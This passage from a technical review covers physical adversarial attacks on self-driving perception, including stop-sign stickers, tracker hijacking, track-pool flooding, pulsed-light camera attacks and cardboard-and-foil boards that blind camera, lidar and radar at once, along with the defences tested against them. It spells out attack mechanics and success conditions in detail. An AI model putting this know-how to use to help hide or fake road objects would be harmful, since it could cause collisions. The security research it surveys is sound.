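Eykholt and colleagues expected a real system to rely on the majority of its predictions. YOLO missed their signs in most frames, so a majority vote would help the attacker. If frames were independent, a vote over nine frames would raise the poster's outdoor success rate against YOLO from 72.5% to 93%, and the stickers' from 63.5% to 80%. Against Faster R-CNN, the same vote would lower the poster's success rate from 40.2% to 27%.

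Even that last benefit depends on errors being independent between frames, which is unlikely when the pattern is fixed. At 35 mph and 30 frames a second, a sign 50 m away grows by only about 1% in the image between frames, while the print, the light and the network stay the same. An ordinary adversarial example might well still fail from one frame to the next, because a 1% change is five times the zoom that corrected the label on OpenAI's cat. EOT selects patterns that are insensitive to such changes, so it makes the errors in neighbouring frames more alike as well as more frequent.

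The effect on a vote can be large. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, nine frames are worth 1.8 independent frames and 25 frames are worth 1.9. More frames can never take the figure above $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case. Real correlations shrink as frames get further apart, so frames spread over a longer stretch of road would be worth more than this.

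The stop-sign papers report counts of frames, which aren't enough to calculate $\rho$. Still, the errors they describe occur in runs of consecutive frames. Lu and colleagues' extreme pattern mostly worked at far and middle distances and mostly failed nearby. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers did especially badly once part of the sign had left the camera's view.

Correlation can also help the car. A tracker can accept the sign much sooner if the detector's correct frames are consecutive than if they are scattered.

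### What the attacker has to know

Chen and colleagues had full access to Faster R-CNN, the model they attacked, and their signs often failed against other models. They tested seven other detectors on photographs of the signs taken from 15 positions. Faster R-CNN had missed one sign in all 367 frames of its drive-by test, but six of the seven found that sign in all 15 photographs, and the seventh found it in 12. Another sign fooled one of the seven in every photograph and two in none. An attacker who can't test a pattern on the target therefore has little basis for predicting whether it will work.

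This matters most for robotaxis, whose software is private, and less for driver-assistance systems, because an attacker can buy the car and experiment on it, as the McAfee researchers did with a strip of tape.

Attackers can also improve transfer by averaging over several models, just as EOT averages over views. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches optimized against two detectors together, which substantially reduced the performance of detectors not used in the design. For sign classifiers, *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that patches along the edge of a sign transferred with success rates of up to 74.0%, but patches made on three of its four networks transferred poorly to the fourth.

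Newer network designs don't remove the problem. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reused the method of Evtimov's group to make two printed bars for a 35 mph sign, without using the classifiers it then tested. Four classifiers, two of them transformers (a newer type of network than those in the 2018 tests), labelled the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. With the paper's proposed defence, they were right in 12. The test used only four distances, all under 5 m, so it provides little evidence about what happens as a car approaches a sign.

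It is also hard to tell whether attacks on detectors have improved overall. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* that a thorough comparison is nearly impossible because papers use different datasets and measures of success.

A second model in the same car can expose a pattern designed to fool only the first. For *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), researchers printed a ShapeShifter sign and drove towards it from 50 m. The sign fooled the detector at 25 m and 20 m, but a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, still found the sign in the same camera images. An attacker who knew about the segmentation model could add it to the loss, but the pattern would then have to fool both models.

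The attacker must also anticipate the viewing conditions. Chen and colleagues didn't simulate the distortion caused by a steep viewing angle, and Faster R-CNN recognized all three of their strongest signs from 5 feet away at 60°. Attacks often succeed less at close range, but that may not protect a car from an attack that hides a sign. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which the researchers thought was probably too late for a car to brake safely.

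A pattern that starts working late is a bigger problem for the attacker. *AdROD* (2026), which presents a defence for detectors, tested a printed patch on a stop sign outdoors, with a car-mounted camera approaching from 20 m away. The patch had no effect on an undefended YOLO until frame 126. The detector had found the sign by then, so the patch had to make a tracker drop an object it was already following.

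## How many frames an attack must win

Hiding an object from the start is usually easier than making a tracker drop it later, because there is no track to delete. The number of frames an attack must win therefore depends on the tracker's settings and on when the attack starts working.

### Deleting a track that already exists

Jia and colleagues calculated the requirement for a tracker with R = 60 and H = 6 at 30 frames a second. An attack that only hides a stopped car must make the detector miss it in 60 consecutive frames, because a single detection resets the count. An attack that fails once in every 60 frames never reaches 60 misses in a row, so Jia and colleagues put the required success rate above 59/60, or 98.3%. They wrote that no published attack had come close to that rate.

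It is easy to misread this percentage as a level above which hiding works. If a pattern fools the detector in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, it wins $R$ frames in a row with probability

$$P(R \text{ consecutive misses}) = p^R$$

At a per-frame miss rate of 98.3%, the probability of 60 consecutive misses is only about 36%. At 90%, it is about 0.2%, but if R is 6, the probability of the 6 consecutive misses required is 53%.

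Some driving systems use values that small. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compares settings from a research paper with those of two open-source systems, Baidu's Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) and Autoware.AI (H = 3, R = 5). The table shows the chance of R consecutive misses under each setting. The last column uses the rate at which Eykholt and colleagues' poster fooled YOLO outdoors.

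| Settings | R | 98.3% of frames | 90% of frames | 72.5% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research recommendation | 60 | 36% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Apollo | 6 | 90% | 53% | 15% |
| Autoware.AI | 5 | 92% | 59% | 20% |

An attacker also gets more than one attempt during an approach. At 30 frames a second and a 90% miss rate per frame, the first run of six misses takes about nine frames on average, or 0.3 seconds, while the first run of 60 takes about three minutes. Even at 72.5%, a run of six takes only about 21 frames. Because the settings count frames, R = 6 lasts 0.2 seconds at 30 frames a second but 0.6 seconds at 10.

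Errors in neighbouring frames also tend to occur together, which makes long runs of errors much more likely. Suppose a pattern still fools the detector in 90% of frames overall, but after fooling it in one frame has a 99% chance of fooling it in the next. The probability of fooling it in 60 consecutive frames is then $0.9 \times 0.99^{59}$, or about 50%, compared with 0.2% if the frames were independent. A pattern that fooled the detector in only 60 frames out of 400 would delete the track if those 60 frames were consecutive.

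The ShapeShifter signs, made with a white-box attack in 2018, had arguably met Jia and colleagues' requirement of 60 consecutive misses a year earlier. In one drive, the detector found the sign in only one of 405 frames, so it missed the sign at least 202 times in a row, or for more than eight seconds at 24 frames a second. Jia and colleagues cite that work but discount it because the signs didn't hold up at multiple angles. The drive was also a slow, head-on approach, and the test didn't include a tracker.

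### Preventing a track from forming

The detector never found the ShapeShifter signs often enough to create a track, so the attack wouldn't have had to delete one. To keep an object untracked from first sight, an attack only has to prevent H consecutive detections.

Preventing a tracker from accepting a sign takes a much lower success rate than deleting an existing track. Suppose again that a pattern hides a sign in 72.5% of frames, independently, so that the detector finds it in the other 27.5%. With H = 6, the tracker takes about 106 seconds on average to get six detections in a row and accept the sign. A car travelling at 35 mph covers the last 50 m in 3.2 seconds. With Apollo's H = 4 the average wait is 8 seconds, and with Autoware.AI's H = 3 it is 2.2 seconds. The same pattern would almost never delete an existing track at R = 60.

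Engineers can't simply lower H to solve this, because H also protects the car against creation attacks, which must win H frames in a row to create a false object. At a success rate of 72.5% per frame, an attack wins any given run of six frames 15% of the time and any given run of three 38% of the time. Some trackers reduce the tradeoff by accepting an object after, for example, four detections in six frames, but the arithmetic above uses the stricter rule that Jia and colleagues describe.

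### Tracker hijacking

Jia and colleagues' main contribution was tracker hijacking, a displacement attack that needs far fewer frames than hiding does, even against an existing track. A pattern on the back of a car makes the detector lose the car's real box and report a similar box slightly to one side. The false box still overlaps the predicted position, so the tracker matches it to the car's track. The Kalman filter then treats the shift as sideways movement.

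A worked example shows how quickly the error can grow. The car is 1.8 m wide and isn't moving sideways, and the filter uses the gains from the earlier example, $K_p = 0.5$ and $K_v = 3$ per second. In each attacked frame, the detector places the false box 0.6 m to the side of the car's position as predicted by the filter. The last column gives the intersection over union between the filter's next prediction and the real car.

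| Attacked frames | Error in tracked position | False sideways velocity | Overlap with the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.66 m | 3.6 m/s | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.08 m | 5.4 m/s | 0.18 |

If the tracker rejects matches with an overlap below 0.3, three frames are enough. When the attack stops and the detector finds the real car again, the tracker can no longer match that detection to the old track. The old track keeps moving sideways at its false velocity for up to R frames, and the real car doesn't get a new track until the detector has found it H times.

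The errors accumulate, so the attacker only has to add a small one each time. In a hiding attack, by contrast, the filter keeps predicting the object's position from its last good velocity.

To test the idea, Jia and colleagues sampled 100 clips at random from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public set of driving videos, then selected 20 of them by hand. In ten they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the lane. The detector was YOLOv3.

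For every combination of R and H tested, the attack had to fool the detector in two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while simply hiding the object for fewer than R frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. Hiding worked in those cases because the camera car changed direction while the object was missing, so the object reappeared away from its predicted position. The attack needed only one frame in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the measurement noise assumed in the filter. Making a parked car appear to move into the road took fewer frames than making a car appear to move out of the lane, because the false velocity differed more from the track's original velocity.

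These results show that the tracker is vulnerable to a few well-placed false boxes, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker can produce those boxes. The near-100% figure applies when the attack fools the detector in all three frames. Jia and colleagues edited the patterns into recorded video and calculated a new one for each frame, whereas a printed patch can't change between frames. They also tested only trackers that match boxes by overlap, although they expected the approach to extend to trackers that compare appearance.

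### A printed patch on a real car

Five years later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-ran Jia and colleagues' method with Apollo's tracker in *ControlLoc* and found it much less effective. It succeeded 24.8% of the time with three of the detectors and 8.3% with the fourth, YOLOX. The method has to erase the car's box and create another nearby, and these aims interfere with each other. Too much weight on erasing made the box vanish, which is the error trackers tolerate best, while too much weight on creating left the box where it was or made the detector report several.

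Ma and colleagues pursued one aim at a time, switching between aims according to which boxes the detector still reported. They also calculated where on the car's rear the patch would work best. Attacks using that position succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 20% for a random position. Across four detectors, four trackers and two sets of driving videos, their digital attack succeeded 98.1% of the time, and successful attacks took an average of 2.8 frames. Apollo's tracker was the hardest to hijack, losing the car 96.9% of the time.

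They then printed patches 29 inches (74 cm) square, fixed them to the back of a saloon car and filmed it with a camera set up like Apollo's. Apollo's detector and tracker lost the real car in 77.5% of the clips (31 of 40). The rate was 85% on a sunlit rooftop and 70% inside a dim car park. Without the patch, the tracker never lost the car.

This is good evidence that tracker hijacking doesn't depend on changing the pattern in every frame. The attacker knew the detector's internals but not the tracker's, which suggests that keeping the tracker secret offers little protection if it works in the usual way, though keeping the detector secret may offer more. The test was also limited to 40 clips from one institution, with a large, conspicuous patch in clear daytime weather.

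Ma and colleagues describe AttrackZone, an earlier attack from 2022 that used projected light to hijack trackers that follow one marked target. Self-driving cars need a different type of tracker, which follows many objects at once.

### Making the tracker late

An attacker can also delay the tracker's output without misleading it about any particular object. The tracker compares new detections with all the tracks in its pool, including those that currently have no matching detection. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this work grows in proportion to $K \cdot M^2$, where $K$ is the number of detections and $M$ is the number of tracks. Doubling the number of tracks therefore quadruples the work, even if the number of detections stays the same.

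The attack projects changing patterns of light onto surfaces near the car, and the detector mistakes parts of them for objects. Most of these false objects don't last long enough to appear in the tracker's output, but they stay in its pool because of R. In one digital test, the pool held about 2,400 tracks while the tracker reported four objects on average, so the output gave little sign of an attack.

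The researchers projected the patterns in a car park, filmed a U-turn and a left turn, and ran the videos through three trackers on three computers. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds and ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, and 99% of it came from tracking. A car at 35 mph travels 39 m in 2.5 seconds, almost twice the distance it needs to stop. BoostTrack+, the most accurate of the three trackers, was also the slowest under attack because it does more work on each detection.

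A production car might handle this better than the test computers did, because its software could discard late results or slow the car down when results stop arriving. The attack also needs a projector, suitable surfaces and light dim enough for the patterns to show. Patterns designed for one detector had almost no effect on two others, although designing them for all three together solved that problem.

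SlowPerception proposes a limit on the number of tracks but doesn't test one. Its measurements suggest such a limit could work. In the digital tests, an ordinary scene produced a pool of about 26 tracks. An older attack that produced about 500 tracks in the car park caused a total delay of only a quarter of a second. A limit of a few hundred would leave ample room for real traffic, provided the tracker doesn't discard real objects to make room for false ones.

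### When the attack wins almost every frame

Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict Jia and colleagues, concluding in *Adversarial Tracking* that attacking the detector alone is enough to compromise a tracking system. They tested four trackers with two detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator, and altered 300 consecutive frames on each of seven maps. HOTA, a standard tracking score, fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3. With YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%.

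The two findings are compatible. Wu and colleagues' attack could change every pixel of every frame, and it filled the image with false boxes rather than hiding one object from an existing track. In the worst case there were almost nine errors for each real object. False boxes that keep appearing in similar places will satisfy any reasonable hit count. A large number of false boxes also lowers HOTA even if the tracker links the real objects correctly, because HOTA combines detection accuracy with the accuracy of linking detections over time.

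Their results do show a limited benefit from tracking. The attack built up gradually, and the trackers were largely unaffected in the first frames, when false boxes were still rare. A single fixed alteration for all frames was also generally less effective. It produced mostly false birds with YOLOv3 and false chairs with YOLOv4, which a system that tracks vehicles would often ignore.

### Several exposures in one frame

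To record both bright and dark areas, some cameras take a quick series of exposures of different lengths and merge them into one frame before passing it to the detector. This technique, called temporal high dynamic range, assumes that the light stays about the same throughout the series. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) break this assumption with pulsed light, which reaches some exposures more than others. The merged frame can come out too bright or, less intuitively, too dark.

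The effect varied widely across the eight cameras tested. Compared with steady light from the same source, pulsed light made half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames at least 80% darker. Several other cameras mainly produced brighter images. Pulsed light also darkened 27% of frames by at least half on a camera that doesn't merge exposures, so merging can't explain all the darkening.

In the test closest to driving, the researchers parked a car fitted with a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. They placed the light 3 m directly in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23 of 100 frames, but the areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian never did. OpenPilot's screen also stopped showing either a clear or a blocked path. The researchers don't attribute this to a particular part of the software.

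On the frame count alone, this attack would be unlikely to delete a track. If each frame independently had a 23% chance of hiding the cone, the chance of six in a row would be about 0.015%. But the dark frames may have been consecutive, and a detector may still recognize a cone in a dark image. The effect weakens with distance and in brighter surroundings, so the attack is less of a threat to a moving car in daylight.

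Software inside the camera can defend against this fairly directly by comparing the exposures before merging them. In 756 simulated night scenes, the researchers' filter identified the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. It reduced the typical brightness error from 60% to 13%. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per frame, about three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second, so it would need to run much faster in a car.

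### Networks that remember

Newer perception systems often combine frames inside a neural network. *OnlineBEV* (2025) distinguishes parallel fusion, which combines features from a fixed number of past frames, from recurrent fusion, which keeps updating a single memory. Neither design has an explicit R or H.

The memory can still preserve clear evidence of an object from before the attack began, even when the current frame is misleading, as Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvMTO*. Their attack therefore starts earlier. They simulate a stationary, altered traffic cone, generate what the sensors would have recorded of it in each past frame, and design its appearance to mislead the network through both its memory and the current image. Against BEVFormer, a camera-based detector with a recurrent memory, this suppressed detection of the cone better than a version that used the same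 past frames but did not account for how changes to the cone affected the memory.

This resembles the difference between deleting a track and preventing one. If a printed object is misleading from the first frame it appears in, the memory may never contain a clear view of it. The experiment doesn't show how often the attack would work on the road, because it was a white-box simulation on recorded data and used only scenes in which the detectors could find the unaltered cone. Cui and colleagues also describe SABER, an earlier attack that places an altered object in the scene to disrupt detection of other vehicles across camera frames.

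Some networks also track objects, representing each one as a list of numbers, called a query, that they pass from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks on these networks. One creates persistent false objects that use up the limited number of queries and push out real objects. The other corrupts the queries so that the network can't connect an object with its own past. On two standard pedestrian video datasets, the attacks lowered the tracking score HOTA by up to about 30 points and increased mistaken identities more than tenfold.

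Bouzidi and colleagues explain that learned memory weakens an error confined to one frame but carries a corrupted state forward. By contrast, they say, conventional trackers contain such errors because they match objects afresh in each frame. This contrast is too strong, because in tracker hijacking a Kalman filter also carries a false velocity forward. Learned memory does hold more than position and velocity, though, so an attacker has more to corrupt. The physical versions of these attacks, which use sound to shake the camera or electromagnetic interference to disturb its electronics, were only simulated.

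### Checking whether a track is plausible

The history that carries errors forward can also expose them. Man and colleagues' PercepGuard predicts an object's type from how its box moves and changes size over time, then compares the prediction with the detector's label. If the detector labels an object a pedestrian but its box moves like a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. *FlyTrap* (2025), which presents an attack on systems that follow a single target, reports that PercepGuard caught 99.0% of attacks in its original evaluation and raised false alarms 5.0% of the time.

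An independent test was less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 sequences in which a detector mistook cars for pedestrians, and PercepGuard achieved an F1 score of 0.781 on them. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. False alarms also matter, because a car couldn't brake for each one. If 5% of ordinary tracks trigger a false alarm, independently, a scene with 20 tracks has a 64% chance of at least one.

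PercepGuard checks whether an object's label matches its movement, so it has little to detect when an attack leaves the label unchanged and moves the object's box only slightly. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which small changes to an object's box made the car mispredict the object's path. One version of FlyTrap's attack triggered PercepGuard 2.8% of the time, which is below the detector's original false-alarm rate.

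FlyTrap also tested VOGUES, a defence that compares the tracker's result with those of a separate object detector and a body-pose model. VOGUES raised alarms more often under attack than in ordinary tracking, because the attack didn't fool the extra detector consistently across frames and videos. Fooling two models at once over many frames is still difficult.

Checking a track against the physical limits of a vehicle looks more promising against hijacking. The 2024 paper on attacking path forecasts proposes a check of this kind and reports a good balance between effectiveness and overhead. In the worked example of tracker hijacking, the car's sideways velocity rose from zero to 5.4 m/s in a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 54 m/s². That is more than five times gravity and far beyond what any road car can do. If the tracker rejected sideways accelerations above 8 m/s², the attacker would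 need about half a second, or 15 frames, to push the track far enough from the real car.

But such a check has to allow for ordinary detector errors. In the earlier example of an unattacked car, a harmless position error of 0.3 m changed the estimated velocity by 0.9 m/s in one frame, which is an apparent acceleration of 27 m/s². A strict single-frame limit would reject many good measurements. Averaging over a longer period would avoid this but give a short attack more time to do damage before the check responds.

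Other defences look for inconsistency in the images or detections themselves. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (2023) applies an attack detector to each image in a sequence and takes a majority vote. *AD²* (2026) trains a model to recognize inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive moments. *Weighted Average Precision* compares the detections in each frame with those in a slightly degraded copy. Its defence counts only attacks that last longer than R as valid, on the assumption that the tracker compensates for shorter ones, so it would exclude a hijacking that takes three frames.

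Checks on tracks also can't help with an object that is never tracked. If a pattern hides a stopped car from the moment it comes into view, the tracker has no box whose movement, size or label it could check. The self-driving car would need evidence from outside that camera's detections, such as a lidar return, to detect the stopped car.

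## Attacks that deceive every sensor at once

Lidar can reveal a stopped car that the camera has missed, but only if the lidar's detector recognizes the car, and an attacker can target that detector too. Defenders of sensor fusion expected it to be very hard to fool every sensor at once, because three independent attacks that each work 30% of the time all succeed together only about 3% of the time. That figure rises to 86% if each attack works 95% of the time, and researchers have since designed objects that come close to these higher rates on several sensors at once.

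### One shape for camera and lidar

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to make an object that both camera and lidar detectors would miss. Stickers barely affect lidar, and nobody had shown that laser pulses could fool a camera's detector. An attacker using both would also have had to synchronize them. Their method, MSF-ADV (for multi-sensor fusion), changes an object's shape instead. A dent in a traffic cone changes where laser pulses strike it, as well as the cone's outline and shading in the camera image. They did not change the colour, so the result looks like a slightly battered cone.

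The calculation applies expectation over transformation to two detectors at once. It starts from a mesh, a surface made of small triangles, and moves the corners of the triangles to find the altered shape $S'$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[C_{\text{lidar}}(t(S')) + C_{\text{camera}}(t(S'))\big] + \lambda\,L_r(S')$$

The two $C$ terms are the detectors' confidence that they have found an object, $T$ is a set of random rotations and positions on the road, and $L_r$ penalizes rough surfaces that would be hard to print. In the main tests, no corner could move more than 2 cm along any axis.

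Finding this shape efficiently requires gradients, which measure how much each detector's confidence would change if a corner of the mesh moved slightly. Cao and colleagues obtained the sensor part of these gradients by adapting existing graphics software. One program calculates where each laser pulse would strike the mesh, and another draws the same mesh in the camera image. Both use the sensors' known positions on the car, so the two versions stay consistent.

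The next step in the lidar software was harder. The detectors they attacked divide the space around the car into cells and summarize the points in each one, for instance by their number and average height. A point is either inside a cell or outside it. Moving the point slightly usually changes nothing, and then the count jumps when the point crosses a boundary, so the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth score. For a cell of length $L$ centred at $u_m$, a point at $u$ scores

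$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 - \tanh\big(\mu\,(|u-u_m| - L/2)\big)\Big]$$

along one axis. The score is close to 1 inside the cell, exactly ½ at the boundary and close to 0 outside, and $\mu$ sets how sharply it falls. Multiplying the scores for the three axes gives a smooth version of "inside the cell", from which the attacker can calculate all the summaries. The steepness matters. For a point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre of a cube with sides of length 1, simple linear blending gives a score of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5, although the point is well inside. The formula above gives nearly 1.

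Fusion rules have no useful gradients either. Apollo and Autoware.AI, the two open-source driving systems in the study, both use late fusion with hand-written rules for matching and ranking the detections. Cao and colleagues didn't need to model these rules, because no rule can recover an object that neither detector found.

### Which tests were physical

Cao and colleagues combined two lidar detectors, from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, with two camera detectors, one from Apollo 5.5 and the YOLOv3 model included in Autoware.AI. They tested a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in. They used 100 scenes per object from KITTI, a public set of recorded drives with camera and lidar data, and counted an attack as successful only if both the lidar and the camera detector missed the object.

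| Test | Setting | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, bench and toy car in 100 scenes each | Objects added digitally to real recordings | Camera and lidar | Both missed the object in 91–100% of scenes |
| 75 cm cube on a road | Physical, full size | Lidar only | Lidar missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Cone at about one-seventh scale | Physical, in a laboratory | Camera and lidar | Both missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
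| Apollo driving at 30 km/h towards the cone | Fully simulated | Camera and lidar | 100 collisions in 100 drives |

The cone and the bench succeeded in every recorded scene. Random dents of about the same average size succeeded in only 8%, so the effect depends on the calculated shape. The cone succeeded more than 95% of the time on average at distances from 5 to 35 m, which include the 20 m a car needs to stop from 35 mph.

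In the closed-loop simulated drives, the attack had a system-level success rate of 100%, whereas Apollo stopped for an ordinary cone every time. In the logs, both detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so the tracker never received a detection it could use to start a track.

The physical evidence is weaker. Cao and colleagues lost access to their test car early in the project, so they never tested a full-size object with a camera. The cube test also used the older lidar detector. The miniature cone was tested with both sensors, but it represented a full-size cone only 3 to 3.5 m away, and a car travelling at 30 km/h needs almost 6 m to stop. This test shows that the shape still works after printing, but not that a real car would fail to detect the cone from where it must start braking.

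### An object on a vehicle's roof

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) tried to hide whole vehicles by placing an object on the vehicles' roofs. They optimized the object's shape and colour, and designed one object per dataset to work on any vehicle in any scene. They attacked a feature-level fusion network and ran all of their tests digitally.

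The object hid vehicles far less often than Cao and colleagues' cone hid itself. The table shows the share of detected vehicles that the network no longer detected with the object present, in KITTI and in XENITH, a larger set of recordings from North American cities.

| What the design targeted | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random object) | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Lidar branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
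| Camera branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Even these rates may overstate the danger. Tu and colleagues counted a vehicle as lost if no predicted box overlapped the real one by more than 0.7. Some "hidden" vehicles may therefore have had a box that was only slightly out of place, and a self-driving car might still have braked for them.

The attack worked mainly through the camera. Objects designed to fool a lidar-only detector hid 31.9% of vehicles in KITTI and 23.8% in XENITH. Adding a camera made almost no difference to the attack's success on one dataset and nearly doubled it on the other, although it made the detector harder to fool through lidar alone.

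The rooftop object also made the network detect vehicles that weren't there, sometimes far behind the real vehicle. The network combines the sensors by projecting each lidar point onto the image and giving the point the image features at that location. A point 50 m behind the object can land next to it in the image and pick up the object's misleading features. At least one false vehicle appeared in 4.4% of attempts on KITTI and 11.8% on XENITH.

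### Cardboard and foil against three sensors

Neither of these objects was designed to fool radar. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) attacked all three sensors with pieces of cardboard that carry metal foil and a printed colour patch. The patch misleads the camera's detector. The boards add lidar points near the target car and block others, which misleads the lidar's detector. The foil reflects radio waves away from the radar, like a tilted mirror. It only has to weaken the car's echo, not cover the car, because radar software ignores echoes below a threshold. Engineers can't set that threshold very low without causing false alarms from trees and lamp posts.

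Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem of the lidar cells by splitting the calculation in two. They found that the boards' positions strongly affected all three sensors, while the boards' size and angle hardly affected the lidar's detector. They therefore chose the positions with a trial-and-error search that doesn't need gradients, then used gradients to adjust the colours for the camera and the angles for the radar.

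The researchers tested the boards with a real Lincoln equipped with all three sensors. The car drove towards a Honda saloon, from 30 m away to 5 m away, at two locations. Two small drones each held up one board, and the boards together covered about a quarter of a square metre. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found the Honda.

| Sensor | Without boards | With boards |
|---|---|---|
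| Lidar | 97% | 4% |
| Camera | 99% | 7% |
| Radar | 100% | 0% |
| At least one of the three | 100% | 10% |

This result undermines the usual argument from independence. If the lidar and camera had missed the car independently during the attack, both would have missed it in 0.96 × 0.93, or 89%, of frames. Both actually missed it in 90%. Their errors during the attack were therefore close to independent, but this hardly helped because each sensor failed in almost every frame. The boards caused both sensors to fail, and a calculation based on each sensor's ordinary error rate would leave out this shared cause.

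The boards worked best at long range. No sensor detected the Honda from more than 15 m away, which is too close for a car travelling at 35 mph to stop in time. Between 10 m and 5 m, at least one sensor detected it in 24% of frames. If detections were independent from frame to frame, any given run of four frames would have a 0.3% chance of satisfying Apollo's hit count of 4.

Zhu and colleagues tested for collisions by feeding the perception results into Apollo's planning software, not by crashing the Lincoln. The software stopped 8 m short of the Honda without the boards and collided with it in both places when the boards were present. They drove the Lincoln at no more than 20 mph, so the effect at higher speeds is untested.

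The attack also works without drones. In another test, the researchers fixed the boards to the target car, one as an advertising poster and the other as part of a roof sign. Lidar detected the car in 6% of frames, the camera in 1% and the radar in none.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their boards, which were designed to deceive radar as well as cameras and lidar, with a 3D-printed rooftop object that was not designed to deceive radar. In 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, the rooftop object cut the camera's detection rate to 1% and the lidar's to 51%, but the radar still detected every vehicle. Under a rule that accepts a detection from any sensor, the rooftop object therefore never hid a vehicle, while the boards did so in 94% of scenes.

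### False objects on which the sensors agree

A creation attack can exploit a fusion system's trust in agreement between sensors. Software that gives more weight to an object when two sensors report it is making a reasonable inference, which Bayes' rule expresses as

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{LR}_{\text{camera}} \times \text{LR}_{\text{lidar}}$$

Each likelihood ratio, LR, is how many times more likely the sensor is to report a pedestrian when one is there than when the spot is empty. Suppose the odds that a pedestrian is at a particular spot are 1 to 1,000 before either sensor reports, and both ratios are 100. A camera report alone raises the odds to 1 to 10, so the software might reasonably wait for more evidence. A matching lidar report raises them to 10 to 1. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sensors err independently. If one attacker produced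 both signals, the second report adds almost no evidence, yet the software still treats it as strong confirmation.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, propose an attack on early fusion that deceives the camera and lidar together. An infrared projector would make a pedestrian or car appear in the camera image, while a second device injected a matching cluster of lidar points. When the fusion software projected those points onto the image, they would land on the false pedestrian or car and pick up its features. The network would then receive a shape and an appearance that agree.

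Khan and Hasan pasted matching images and point clusters into 400 KITTI scenes, at distances of 20 to 40 m, without building either device. The detector reported 342 of the false objects (85.5%) as real, including 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians. Its average confidence in these detections was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians, the latter close to the threshold of 0.5.

The experiment shows that a detector can accept realistic false data. This is less surprising than the success rate might suggest, because the researchers copied the objects from other KITTI scenes, and a detector that works well on real cars and pedestrians should recognize most of them. They also didn't test the lidar points without the matching image, so the success rate doesn't measure how much the agreement between the sensors contributed. PointPillars, the detection network they used, might have accepted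 many of the objects from the lidar points alone.

Producing the same data on a road would be much harder. KITTI's lidar completes ten scans a second, and a car at 35 mph moves 1.6 m between scans. The attacker would need to keep both signals aligned as the car approached, despite sunlight that weakens the infrared image. If the tracker updated on every scan and used a hit count of 4, the attacker would have to maintain that alignment for four scans in a row, but the experiment tested only single scenes. Khan and Hasan call the attack black-box, but the attacker would have to estimate the relative positions of the car's camera and lidar.

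### Two cameras and a repeated pattern

Stereo cameras can be wrong together even when each one records the scene accurately. The software finds the same feature in both images and measures how far it shifts sideways between them. With focal length $f$ in pixels, a distance $B$ between the cameras and a shift of $d$ pixels, the distance to the feature is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

A repeated pattern makes it hard to tell which features match between two camera images. If the cameras are 0.3 m apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 20 m away shifts by 15 pixels from one image to the other. If the car carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, matching a stripe with its neighbor can give a shift of 20 pixels, which puts the car at 15 m, or 10 pixels, which puts it at 30 m.

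The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. They found it in both conventional stereo software and neural networks. In a driving test, projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The announcement doesn't report how often this happened.

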